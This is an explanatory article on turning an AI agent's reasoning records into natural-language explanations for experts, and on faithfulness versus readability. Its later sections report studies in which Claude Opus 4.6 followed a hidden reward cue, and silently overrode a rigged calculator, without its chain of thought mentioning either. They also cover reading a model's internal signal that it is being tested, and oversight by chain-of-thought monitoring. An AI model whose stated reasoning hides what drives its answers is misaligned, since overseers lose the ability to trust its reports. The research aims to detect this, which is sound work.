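# Explaining an AI agent's reasoning to domain experts in natural language, and what readability costs in transparency

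## What an explanation of an agent's reasoning is, and what can be traded away

An AI agent chooses actions or conclusions over several steps in pursuit of a goal. When an agent recommends something to a physician or an intelligence analyst, that person often wants to know why. An explanation system answers by turning some record of the agent's steps into text. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) counts Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, among the first systems to explain their actions. Users could ask it "why" and "how", and it answered from a stored trace of its execution. Today's language models can write smooth prose on almost any subject, whether or not it matches the steps behind a decision.

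Suppose that an agent watches ship traffic for a coast guard. It collects position reports, compares them with charts of closed waters, looks up radio faults, and one night flags a cargo ship, the *Corrin Bay*, for illegal fishing. The analyst on duty has to decide whether to send a patrol boat. She first opens the agent's inference steps:

1. Declared type: cargo. Source: transponder.
2. 02:10–02:50, speed under 1 knot, position inside Closed Area 4.
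3. 02:50–05:35, no position reports. Next report: inside Closed Area 4.
4. No reception fault on file for 02:50–05:35. Inference: crew switched transponder off.
5. Type not fishing + stop over 10 min in closed area + concealment. Conclusion: illegal fishing.

Then she opens the summary that a second program has written for her:

> Shortly after two in the morning, the cargo ship *Corrin Bay* slowed almost to a stop inside a closed fishing area. It then disappeared from the plot for nearly three hours and reappeared in the same area. Cargo ships have little reason to stop there, and the pattern points strongly to illegal fishing.

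The summary omits line 4, where the agent infers that the crew went silent on purpose. Nothing in the summary is false, but its conclusion depends on that inference, and someone who reads only the summary cannot see that the agent made it. The analyst may well know that reception along this coast fails in bad weather and that nobody files a fault report when it does. Seeing line 4 would give her a reason to phone the coast station.

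The ship is fictional, but the details have real counterparts. *Handling of Past and Future with Phenesthe+* (2023) contains a rule that raises a warning when a vessel of some other declared type stops in a fishing area for more than ten minutes. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) lists weak coverage and bad weather as innocent causes of a lost signal. The pairing of raw steps with simpler text follows *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which explains the output of a maritime reasoning system. That system answers queries by logical proof and is not an agent in the full sense.

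The numbered lines are a *reasoning record*, which is whatever the system stores about the steps behind a decision. A logic-based program leaves a proof trace, while other software may leave an event log or a search tree. Many language models leave a *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before its answer. The summary is a *post-hoc explanation* because a separate process produced it after the decision. The analyst is a *domain expert*, or subject-matter expert, someone with professional knowledge of the agent's subject but not necessarily of AI.

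*Deference* means following the AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. She is deferring if she sends the boat because the summary reads well, and would have sent it just as readily had the flag been mistaken. Calling the coast station before deciding is not deference, even if she then sends the boat.

*Transparency* is how much of the actual reasoning a reader can inspect and check. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, uses a broader definition that begins with "the understandability and predictability of the system". Under that definition, a more comprehensible text can count as more transparent if it is also accurate. Under the narrower one, the summary makes the agent easier to understand but less transparent.

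### Four properties that readers run together

Someone who calls an explanation "clear" could mean several things. *Fluency* is how natural and well written a text sounds, whatever its content. *Readability* is how easily a reader can follow it; papers on chains of thought often call this legibility. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what produced the decision.

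The five logged lines are not fluent, but an analyst who reads such logs every night can follow them easily, so they are readable for her. If the log is accurate, they are also faithful. They are not very plausible because line 4 is weak, and that weakness is what she most needs to see. The summary is fluent, readable and plausible, but less faithful than the log.

Small changes to the case also show that an explanation can have one of these properties without another. If someone rewrote the summary as one graceful ninety-word sentence with the times out of order, it would still be fluent but hard to follow. The program could also add that the *Corrin Bay* was trawling at eighteen knots. The prose would be as pleasant as before and a member of the public might accept it, but the analyst would not, because trawlers tow their nets at a few knots. If the agent had merely matched the ship's name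 to that of a convicted vessel, a one-line report of that fact would be readable and entirely faithful but quite unconvincing, and the coast guard would see that it had no good reason to send a boat.

Plausibility therefore depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give a medical example in which technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader, while a doctor recognises that the reasoning is flawed. They complain that researchers who measure plausibility usually ignore this difference between readers.

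Readability is a limited guide to an explanation's quality. The scoring instructions in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) count a chain of thought as legible if a person can follow it, even if the reasoning is confused or goes down wrong paths. They separately score coverage, which is whether the reader could get from the text to the final answer without adding any reasoning of their own. A chain of thought in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. The coast-guard summary is legible, but its coverage is incomplete because the reader has to supply the crew's intention herself.

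Language models add a further gap, between the record and the computation underneath it. A proof trace lists inferences that the program made, whereas a chain of thought is generated text that may not report what drove the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat readable human language and faithfulness as two separate conditions that a chain of thought must meet before anyone can rely on it for oversight. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step towards the screen can lose information or add distortion, and an expert normally sees only the last level. A summary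 of the raw trace, for instance, may leave out hedging and backtracking that would have helped a reader judge the model's confidence, and the final text may be less faithful in order to be clearer or more persuasive.

### Where the distinction comes from

Expert-system researchers had encountered a version of the problem by the early 1990s. Wick distinguished the "line of reasoning" that a program follows from the "line of explanation" that a separate process reconstructs afterwards, and thought the separation was mostly good. He pointed out that human experts also forget many details of how they solved a problem and rebuild an account from partial memory and textbook knowledge. The freedom to rebuild the account may be part of why their explanations are good.

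*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) gave the worry its present form by dividing explanations into descriptive and persuasive. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows. If the format is a decision tree of fewer than ten levels, the descriptive explanation is the tree within that limit that best reproduces the model's outputs. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the reader's preferences or knowledge. Herman's term includes ordinary simplification, so it is not necessarily an accusation. Descriptive explanations serve transparency, persuasive ones serve trust and comprehension, and Herman describes the two as in direct conflict.

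Much of Herman's argument concerns how researchers score explanations. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches what they already expect. So a research group that keeps whichever method its test readers rate highest will at some point favor explanations that fit the readers' mistaken expectations over ones that fit the model. Other groups then copy the top-rated methods that get published, and the bias builds up without anyone choosing it.

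Herman proposed two remedies. One is to work in stages: produce the most faithful version first, with no concession to the reader beyond a format people can interpret, and simplify afterwards. A researcher might grow a decision tree forty levels deep and then remove everything below the tenth. Anyone can then compare the two trees and see what the cutting removed. The other remedy is to write the reader into the mathematics. Software that fits an explanation to a model typically minimises the error between them, and Herman would add a penalty for disagreeing with the reader:

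C · Σᵢ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

Here uᵢ is the answer the reader expects in case i, eᵢ is the answer the explanation predicts, and C, a number from 0 to 1, is the reader's tendency to trust their own judgement over the explanation. At C = 0 there is no penalty, and only the match with the model counts. As C rises, the explanation shifts towards what the reader already thought, which moves it away from the model wherever the two disagree. Herman concedes that collecting a reader's knowledge is expensive and never complete, so the formula is more useful for describing the trade-off than for producing explanations.

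Three years after Herman's preprint, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cited it in separating plausibility from faithfulness, and objected that many authors confused the two. They were writing about language-processing models, not agents. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing guarantees that its output reflects how the model decided. They thought the confusion dangerous because, for example, a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might take a convincing explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, list Herman's preprint as withdrawn but still set its distinction beside Jacovi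 and Goldberg's.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people should not grade faithfulness. Anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation that improves users' decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights appear with correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

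Herman sees a tension between faithfulness and fit to the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg hold only that a text can have one without the other, so a text could also have both. The coast-guard case partly supports both views. One more clause in the summary would have restored line 4 with almost no extra reading. But a real agent may take hundreds of steps to reach a flag, and a summary that included them all would be useless to someone deciding whether to send a boat.

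Some loss is therefore unavoidable. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation approximates the reasoning, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead of ruling it faithful or unfaithful. People routinely leave things out of explanations. In an example from Kunz and Kuhlmann, a speaker says that Bert wears shorts because he is in Malta but omits that Malta is warm, and no listener minds. An omission does harm when the reader would have decided differently if they had seen the missing step.

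### Who reads the explanation

Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?*, sort readers into three groups: developers and AI researchers, who build the system; domain experts, who work in the field its decisions concern; and lay users, who are affected by those decisions, such as a patient given a diagnosis or a person refused a loan. This division is still common, although *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) argues that such categories are too coarse to show what a particular person needs to know.

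All three appear in the case of the *Corrin Bay*. The developer wants the log because, if the agent is confusing storms with concealment, the fault is probably in the rule behind line 4. Raw traces suit this work. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, found that the explanation facilities of their day suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its end users, and Blom and colleagues make the same point about proof traces. The ship's captain is the lay user, at least when it comes to AI and surveillance, and wants grounds to contest the accusation.

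The analyst has to make a decision, and Stramandinoli and colleagues describe a similar job in military target recognition, where the software classifies images and is not an agent in the full sense. The software highlights possible targets, and analysts weigh whether the evidence supports or contradicts their hypothesis before they nominate a target. An explanation ought to help them verify the target or know when to override the software. Ribera and Lapedriza add that domain experts are the people who notice a system's failures, and that they may hope to learn from the system and may be legally responsible for the final decision.

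*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes domain experts as familiar with the peculiarities of the data but not with machine learning, and developers as having little or no knowledge of the domain. The analyst already knows what a closed area is, and she can reject the eighteen-knot trawler at a glance. But her knowledge could also mislead her. She has seen crews switch off their transponders before, so when she reads that the ship "disappeared", she may infer that its crew did the same without noticing that the inference is her own. Her knowledge of fishing makes her a better judge than the public of whether an explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show her the agent's reasoning, so she has no independent way to judge whether the explanation is faithful.

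Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that experts could evaluate a language model's explanation as an argument, without assuming that it reports how the model reached its conclusion. The analyst could read the summary that way, but the argument is missing line 4, and she would have to notice that unaided. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that an unfaithful explanation is unsafe to act on.

Developers also can't just give everyone the record. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), the traces of early knowledge-based systems were largely unintelligible to end users because subject-matter experts did not recognise the machine's way of reasoning. Someone has to select from the record and rewrite it, which raises the questions of whether fluent, readable text does more for people who already know the subject than make them more willing to defer, and how far a writer, human or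 machine, can make the text easier to read before it stops showing what the agent did. Much of the best evidence on both questions comes from decision-support programs that offer a single prediction or recommendation. An agent that works through hundreds of steps gives the writer far more to leave out.

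## Getting a record of the reasoning to explain from

An explanation can be no more faithful than the record it is based on, because whoever writes it, human or program, has nothing else to work from. If the ship-watching agent had not logged line 4, a summary of its log could have mentioned concealment only by a lucky guess. If line 4 had been wrong about what the agent inferred, even an exact paraphrase would have repeated the mistake.

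Some agents leave no trace or chain of thought. A neural network that learned to act by trial and error leaves little besides its actions, so researchers have to construct a record of its reasoning. For language models, they can also train a second model to describe the numbers inside the first.

### Reciting the rules

Mycin was a consultation program that advised physicians on treating infections with antibiotics. It chose its own next question but was not an agent in the full sense. Experts supplied its knowledge as if-then rules, and it worked through them backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried rules whose conclusions concerned the organism's identity. Any condition it could not yet confirm became a new goal, which it settled by trying more rules or asking the physician.

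In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the record this process left, a "history tree" of goals. For each goal, the tree stored the question Mycin had asked or the rules it had tried, and why any failed rules had failed. The program answered "why" by moving up the tree to the goal that the current question served, and "how" by moving down to the rules or answers that had settled a goal.

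In a sample session, Mycin asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. Mycin replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen), then prints the rule it is trying. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on Mycin's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next goal, identifying the organism. When the physician asks how Mycin determined that the organism was gram-negative, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

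The English came from templates. Programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 standard components, and each component had a phrase with blanks to fill. The program translated the same rules that it ran, so there were few ways for the English to misstate them.

Clancey found that Mycin's rules left out the reasons behind them when he tried to use them to teach medical students through a tutoring program called Guidon. His standard example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. Doctors follow this rule because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Mycin's rule doesn't include this explanation, because the program can withhold the drug correctly without it. The rule had bothered Clancey for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based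 Expert System"* (1993), he recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April on why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand.

Physicians may have good reasons to consider one disease before another, but Mycin tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had typed them in. The true answer to "why did you consider this first?" was often just the rule number. The printed rules also didn't show why some conditions were included. One rule requires that the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, and the age condition is there only because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics. A student could easily mistake it for a medical fact about the infection.

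Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, reached a similar conclusion from a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. In the spring of 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and put questions to him as they went. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which a trace could answer. Others were unsure what the program's questions meant, and others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The trials were informal and he did no formal analysis, so they show that such questions arise but not how often.

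The program's existing explanations could not help with that. When the program checked for myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". Every step was accurate, but several were bookkeeping, and a physician had to infer from the number that the program was lowering the dose. Swartout compared such a program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

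His remedy was to record the reasoning that goes into building the program. XPLAIN contained an automatic programmer that wrote the digitalis adviser from two bodies of knowledge. One held medical facts, for example that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The other held general methods, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. The automatic programmer started from the goal of administering digitalis, split it into smaller goals until it reached executable steps, and saved the whole tree of goals and steps. A physician who asked why the new adviser asked for the potassium level was told that low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the physician then asked the same about calcium,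 the answer was shorter and pointed out the analogy with potassium.

XPLAIN's justification accurately describes how the program was created, because the code derives from those facts and methods. It does not describe the steps the program takes when it runs. Clancey noticed that physicians, too, often cannot say why the rules they follow are correct, or give reasons so slowly that they are clearly not reporting steps they had just taken. So an expert who asks for a justification may want something that even a perfect record of the run would not contain. A proof trace also lacks this justification, and an agent's event log can record the agent's actions exactly but leave out why it chose them.

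### Fitting a stand-in to a learned policy

Most modern agents have no hand-written rules. An agent's *policy* is whatever determines its action in each situation, and in a trained neural network it is a large set of numbers that nobody can read as steps. One solution is to fit a simpler model to the agent's behaviour and explain that model instead.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, do this with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. They need only the situations that the agent met and the actions it took. Fitting the tree means solving

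π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E[L(s, a, π)]

where Π is the set of trees allowed, s is a situation, a is the agent's action in it, and L is a penalty for a tree π that fails to match that action. The chosen tree, π̂, has the lowest average penalty. A tree that makes one small mistake may wander into situations that the agent never met, so the procedure also collects situations that the tree reaches by itself and adds them to the data. The formula rewards agreement with the agent's actions and contains nothing about its reasons.

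The tree is fitted once. Whenever someone asks about an action, the software follows the tree from its root to the leaf for the current situation, lists the tests along the way, and uses templates to turn the list into plain text. A language model then writes the explanation from this text, a description of the task and a few worked examples.

The main test case is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of twenty rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The engineer might move east whether the strategy is to explore every room before clearing any rubble or to clear rubble on sight. The path through the decision tree distinguishes the two strategies, because it consists mostly of tests for unexplored rooms under the first and includes tests for rubble under the second.

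In such ambiguous situations, explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the tree path identified an exploring agent's strategy 90% of the time. Explanations written from samples of the agent's behaviour, or without any record of it, never did. They described the agent as trying to clear rubble and rescue people, the most plausible goals for a rescue robot. Without the path, GPT-4 made the same mistake with agents that walked a fixed route and ignored both victims and rubble. Its explanations identified this behaviour in 80% of cases with the path, 5% with the samples and none without a record. Even with the path, only a quarter of the explanations for exploring agents with a distant destination named the right destination. A human expert scored only twenty explanations for each combination of method, strategy and type of situation.

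In one study, 29 participants, mostly laypeople from a university, predicted the agent's next move more accurately with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on behaviour samples, or a bare template version of the path. However, they did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the sample-based ones. Some acknowledged that a sample-based explanation did not fit what the agent was doing but still rated it as highly or higher. Participants also could not reliably spot invented details.

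The researchers tested accuracy on agents whose strategies they had written by hand, so they knew the correct answers. This choice also favoured the method, because a hand-written strategy is already a set of rules much like a tree. A neural network may respond to a combination of features that no short series of tests in a tree captures. The tree also can't use images, and its path includes only what matters for the current action, so it often gives little indication of what the agent will do next.

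Even a tree that predicts every action can be wrong about the reasons. Suppose that last year the coast guard's agent flagged only ships that had stopped in closed waters, and that all of those ships, and no others, belonged to one company. A tree that tests for the stop and a tree that tests for the owner would fit the flags equally well, and the data would not show whether the agent relied on the stop or the owner. That difference would matter a great deal to the analyst. Zhang and colleagues concede that the method offers no guarantee about the agent's actual decision process, and argue that an explanation needs to be only faithful enough to be useful. They also expect the method to fail where the language model lacks specialised knowledge, as in neurosurgery, which is a serious restriction when the readers are specialists.

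If the agent can run in a simulator, researchers can test its actual policy instead. AXIS, which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) present in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, gives a language model a small set of commands for a driving simulator. The model can use them to remove another car, for example, or to make a given car turn at a certain moment. The simulator replays the scene with that change and returns the result to the language model, which writes an explanation after several rounds. Across five language models and ten driving scenarios, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% over the baselines. Another language model judged correctness, so the result doesn't directly show how human readers would rate the explanations. Replays can show that the car would not have braked if the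 cyclist had been absent, which a fitted tree cannot establish, but they don't reveal the steps that led the policy to brake. They also require a simulator that resembles the real task.

### Taking the chain of thought at its word

A chain of thought looks like a record that needs no extracting, because it is already in words and in order. It often reads like an expert thinking aloud. The model writes it before the answer, so it can affect the answer. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) contrasts this with a separate model's after-the-fact description, which never influences what the first model does.

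The text can affect the answer, but it does not always do so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a failure in Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from their employer, Anthropic. The model kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, to a mathematics problem even though it kept calculating 24 in its chain of thought. An explanation based on those calculations would justify an answer the model did not give.

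Omissions are harder to notice. When the same researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When its instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on details of the prompt and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface. Still, the comparison shows that researchers can catch an omission without looking inside the model, by changing something the text leaves out and checking whether the answer changes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite earlier experiments as a reason not to always rely on a model's written reasoning to find out why it made an error.

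### Putting activations into words

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token (a word or part of a word). The model computes its output from these activations, so they are closer to its actual reasoning than anything it writes, but a person cannot read them.

Several research groups have trained language models to translate activations into natural language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of models, describes one such approach, LatentQA. Its developers give a model an instruction, for example to adopt a certain persona, and take activations from its response. They work out from the instruction how questions about those activations should be answered, then train a second model to give those answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the training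 to yes-or-no classification and to guessing the text before or after an activation.

A user can ask such an oracle almost any question, but the question may give the answer away. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle, when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, confidently replied with a story about memorable brand names. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles given further training. The review concludes that good scores are not enough to show that the second model faithfully analysed the activation.

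Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone. The idea is that if the text is enough to rebuild the activation, it must contain much of the activation's information.

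Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − AR(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here z is the verbaliser's text, AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from it, and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

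This formula doesn't require readable text. The verbaliser could score well with gibberish that the reconstructor could decode, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text while the score rose. Training therefore starts with a warm-up, in which another Claude model reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be keeping track of at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce such descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse, which already gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. A penalty keeps its writing from straying too far from ordinary language. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8, although the quality of the writing declines steadily during training.

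The researchers checked the output in several ways:

- **Known facts.** They picked cases where they could anticipate what an activation contained, such as a user's occupation, and tested whether the text revealed it. Scores rose during training, in one case only from 83% to 86%.
- **Editing the text.** At the end of the first line of a couplet, the verbaliser's text suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.
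- **Other instruments.** A rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A separate technique that traces causal influence inside the model agreed.
- **Training data.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the text showed a fixation on the user's supposed native language. The researchers went looking and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.
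- **Changed conditions.** Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The researchers strengthened or weakened its internal signal for testing and made test prompts more realistic. Mentions of testing in the verbaliser's text generally went up and down as expected, which supports comparisons between conditions but not an estimate of how strongly the model suspects a test.

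The editing experiment is the most persuasive evidence for an explanation system, because it connects the verbaliser's words to what the model does next. The checks also exposed many false statements. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not contain. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. Claims about what the model is thinking cannot be checked this way, and the verbaliser may infer things that the activation does not contain.

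Later work in 2026 is less encouraging about how much a reader can learn from these texts. Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can show that a reader will understand the text correctly. If the verbaliser always swapped the words "cargo" and "fishing" and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but every human reader would be misled. An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, examines implausible verbalisations, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. According to Denamganaï's account of the post, a system that started out with implausible claims reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

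Denamganaï also tested two openly available models. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from among false ones that differed by one or two details. On a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, it scored 12% and about 25% when it read the verbaliser's text, and 92 to 100% with the conversation itself. The text was enough to identify the conversation an activation came from, but not to settle the details. In another test, a hint in the prompt had sometimes caused the model's answer. A simple statistical classifier could detect this in the activation, but the verbaliser's text never mentioned the hint.

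An expert who asks why an agent made a decision usually wants to know what caused it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict which changes to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. The tools did not improve predictions over reading the transcript alone. When a change did affect behaviour, the output of natural language autoencoders included an explicit statement that one thing caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

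Some of this may improve with better training. Working with a small open model, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made the texts substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges, so they limited it to a short final phase. They also found that some useful information, such as the techniques behind an answer to a mathematics problem, appeared early in training and then faded even as reconstruction kept improving.

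The method is also hard to apply to agents that work through hundreds of steps, because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They use the method to find hypotheses about a model's behaviour, then test those by other means. This suits a developer with time to investigate better than an analyst who must decide tonight whether to send a boat.

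| Record | What is guaranteed | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace (Mycin) | The program applied these rules | Why the rules are sound, or why they come in that order |
| Design record (XPLAIN) | The program's code derives from these facts and methods | That the facts are correct |
| Stand-in decision tree | These tests lead to the tree's choice of action | That the agent relied on the same features |
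| Simulator replays (AXIS) | The policy acted this way in the simulator after the change | The steps inside the policy, or the same behaviour outside the simulator |
| Chain of thought | The model wrote this text before its answer | That the text reports what determined the answer |
| Verbalised activation | A second model wrote this text from this activation | That any single claim is true, or that what it describes affected the answer |

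## Choosing which steps to tell the expert

Even an accurate record usually contains more than an expert can read before deciding, so an explanation system has to choose what to include, and the expert cannot dispute a cause it leaves out. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) treats this selection as part of what an explanation is. On this account, when someone asks why an agent behaved as it did, the explainer presents only some of the causes.

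One early method scored the steps in advance. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how Wallis and Shortliffe extended Mycin in 1984 by giving each rule a complexity score and an importance score. The program chose which rules to mention based on these scores, the user's experience and the level of detail the user wanted, so a senior physician and a student could see different rules. But a score fixed in advance can't fit every case. For example, whether a radio fault is on file matters much more when the ship goes silent than when it transmits all night.

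### Deleting steps by type

Blom and colleagues sort the steps by the type of information they contain and delete one type at a time. They explain the output of Consensus, a maritime system that keeps the proof behind each answer. Their software turns that proof into an *explanation graph*. Separate nodes hold *told knowledge*, which people have reported to the system; *background knowledge*, such as the boundaries of fishing zones; *inference rules*; and *inferred knowledge*, which the system derives with those rules. Arrows run from premises through a rule to the conclusion.

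A ship called the *Sea Witch* appears in several of their scenarios. The proof in one of them makes a graph of twelve nodes:

| Type | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Told | (1) The maritime authority reports that the ship is transmitting a false identity number. (2) An aerial patrol reports the ship in the Norfolk Island fishery. |
| Background | (3) The fishery is an exclusive economic zone, where the coastal state controls fishing. |
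| Inferred | (4), (5), (6) Restatements of 1, 2 and 3 as facts. (7) 5 and 6 are both true. (8) 4 and 7 are both true. (9) The ship is probably fishing illegally. |
| Inference rules | (10), (11) Two true statements can be joined into one, which gives 7 and then 8. (12) A ship that transmits a false number in such a zone is probably fishing illegally, which gives 9. |

Three rules then simplify the graph, always in the same order.

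*Flatten Logic* removes restatements and the logical step of joining statements together. As Blom and colleagues define it, the rule would delete nodes 4, 5, 6, 10 and 11 but keep the joined statements, nodes 7 and 8. The texts they showed to readers also omit nodes 7 and 8, so the count below excludes them.

*Flatten Rules* deletes the remaining inference rules, here node 12, on the assumption that a reader who sees the premises and the conclusion can supply the step between them.

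*Filter Knowledge* deletes background knowledge, here node 3.

| Rules applied | Nodes left | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | The authority reports that the *Sea Witch* is transmitting a false number. So it is transmitting a false number. A patrol reports it in the fishery. So it is in the fishery. The fishery is an exclusive economic zone. So the fishery is an exclusive economic zone. So the ship is in the fishery and the fishery is such a zone. So it is transmitting a false number, it is in the fishery, and the fishery is such a zone. Ships that do this in such a zone are probably fishing illegally. So the *Sea Witch* is probably fishing illegally. |
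| Flatten Logic | 5 | The authority reports that the *Sea Witch* is transmitting a false number, and a patrol reports it in the fishery, which is an exclusive economic zone. Ships that do this in such a zone are probably fishing illegally, so the *Sea Witch* probably is. |
| + Flatten Rules | 4 | The authority reports that the *Sea Witch* is transmitting a false number, and a patrol reports it in the fishery, which is an exclusive economic zone. So it is probably fishing illegally. |
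| + Filter Knowledge | 3 | The authority reports that the *Sea Witch* is transmitting a false number, and a patrol reports it in the fishery. So it is probably fishing illegally. |

Blom and colleagues showed readers versions of the first two texts; the last two apply the remaining rules to the same graph.

### Why reaching the conclusion is not enough

Blom and colleagues set one condition on all this deletion. If G is the original graph, G′ the shortened one and c the conclusion, then G ⊨ c and G′ ⊨ c must both hold, where ⊨ means that the right-hand side follows from the left. Taken literally, this is too easy to meet: the conclusion is itself a node, so even a graph that contained nothing else would pass, since c follows from c. A useful test has to ask whether c follows from the other nodes, and in the four-node text it does not. Nothing in nodes 1, 2 and 3 implies illegal fishing unless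 one also accepts the deleted rule. But Blom and colleagues describe their goal as letting the *user* reach the same conclusion, so the condition they need is closer to

P ∪ K ⊨ c

where P is everything left in the shortened graph except the conclusion, and K is whatever the reader already knows. This suits domain experts, whose K is large: a fisheries officer does not need to hear that the Norfolk Island fishery is an exclusive economic zone.

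However, an expert who reads K may reach the conclusion through different reasoning from the system's. Rule 12 is a generalisation from historical data about ships with false numbers. An officer who reads the four-node text might assume that the system treats a false number as a breach of the fishing licence, and agree for that reason. She would not learn that the flag depends on a statistical pattern, which she might have thought too weak to act on.

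A shortened graph can also meet the condition while omitting a whole line of evidence. In another scenario, the *Sea Witch* is carrying turtles it has no licence to catch. If Consensus had proved illegal fishing twice, once from the turtles and once from the false number, either proof would be enough, so a text could leave out the turtles. An officer who then found that the false number was a clerical error would wrongly think that no proof of illegal fishing remained.

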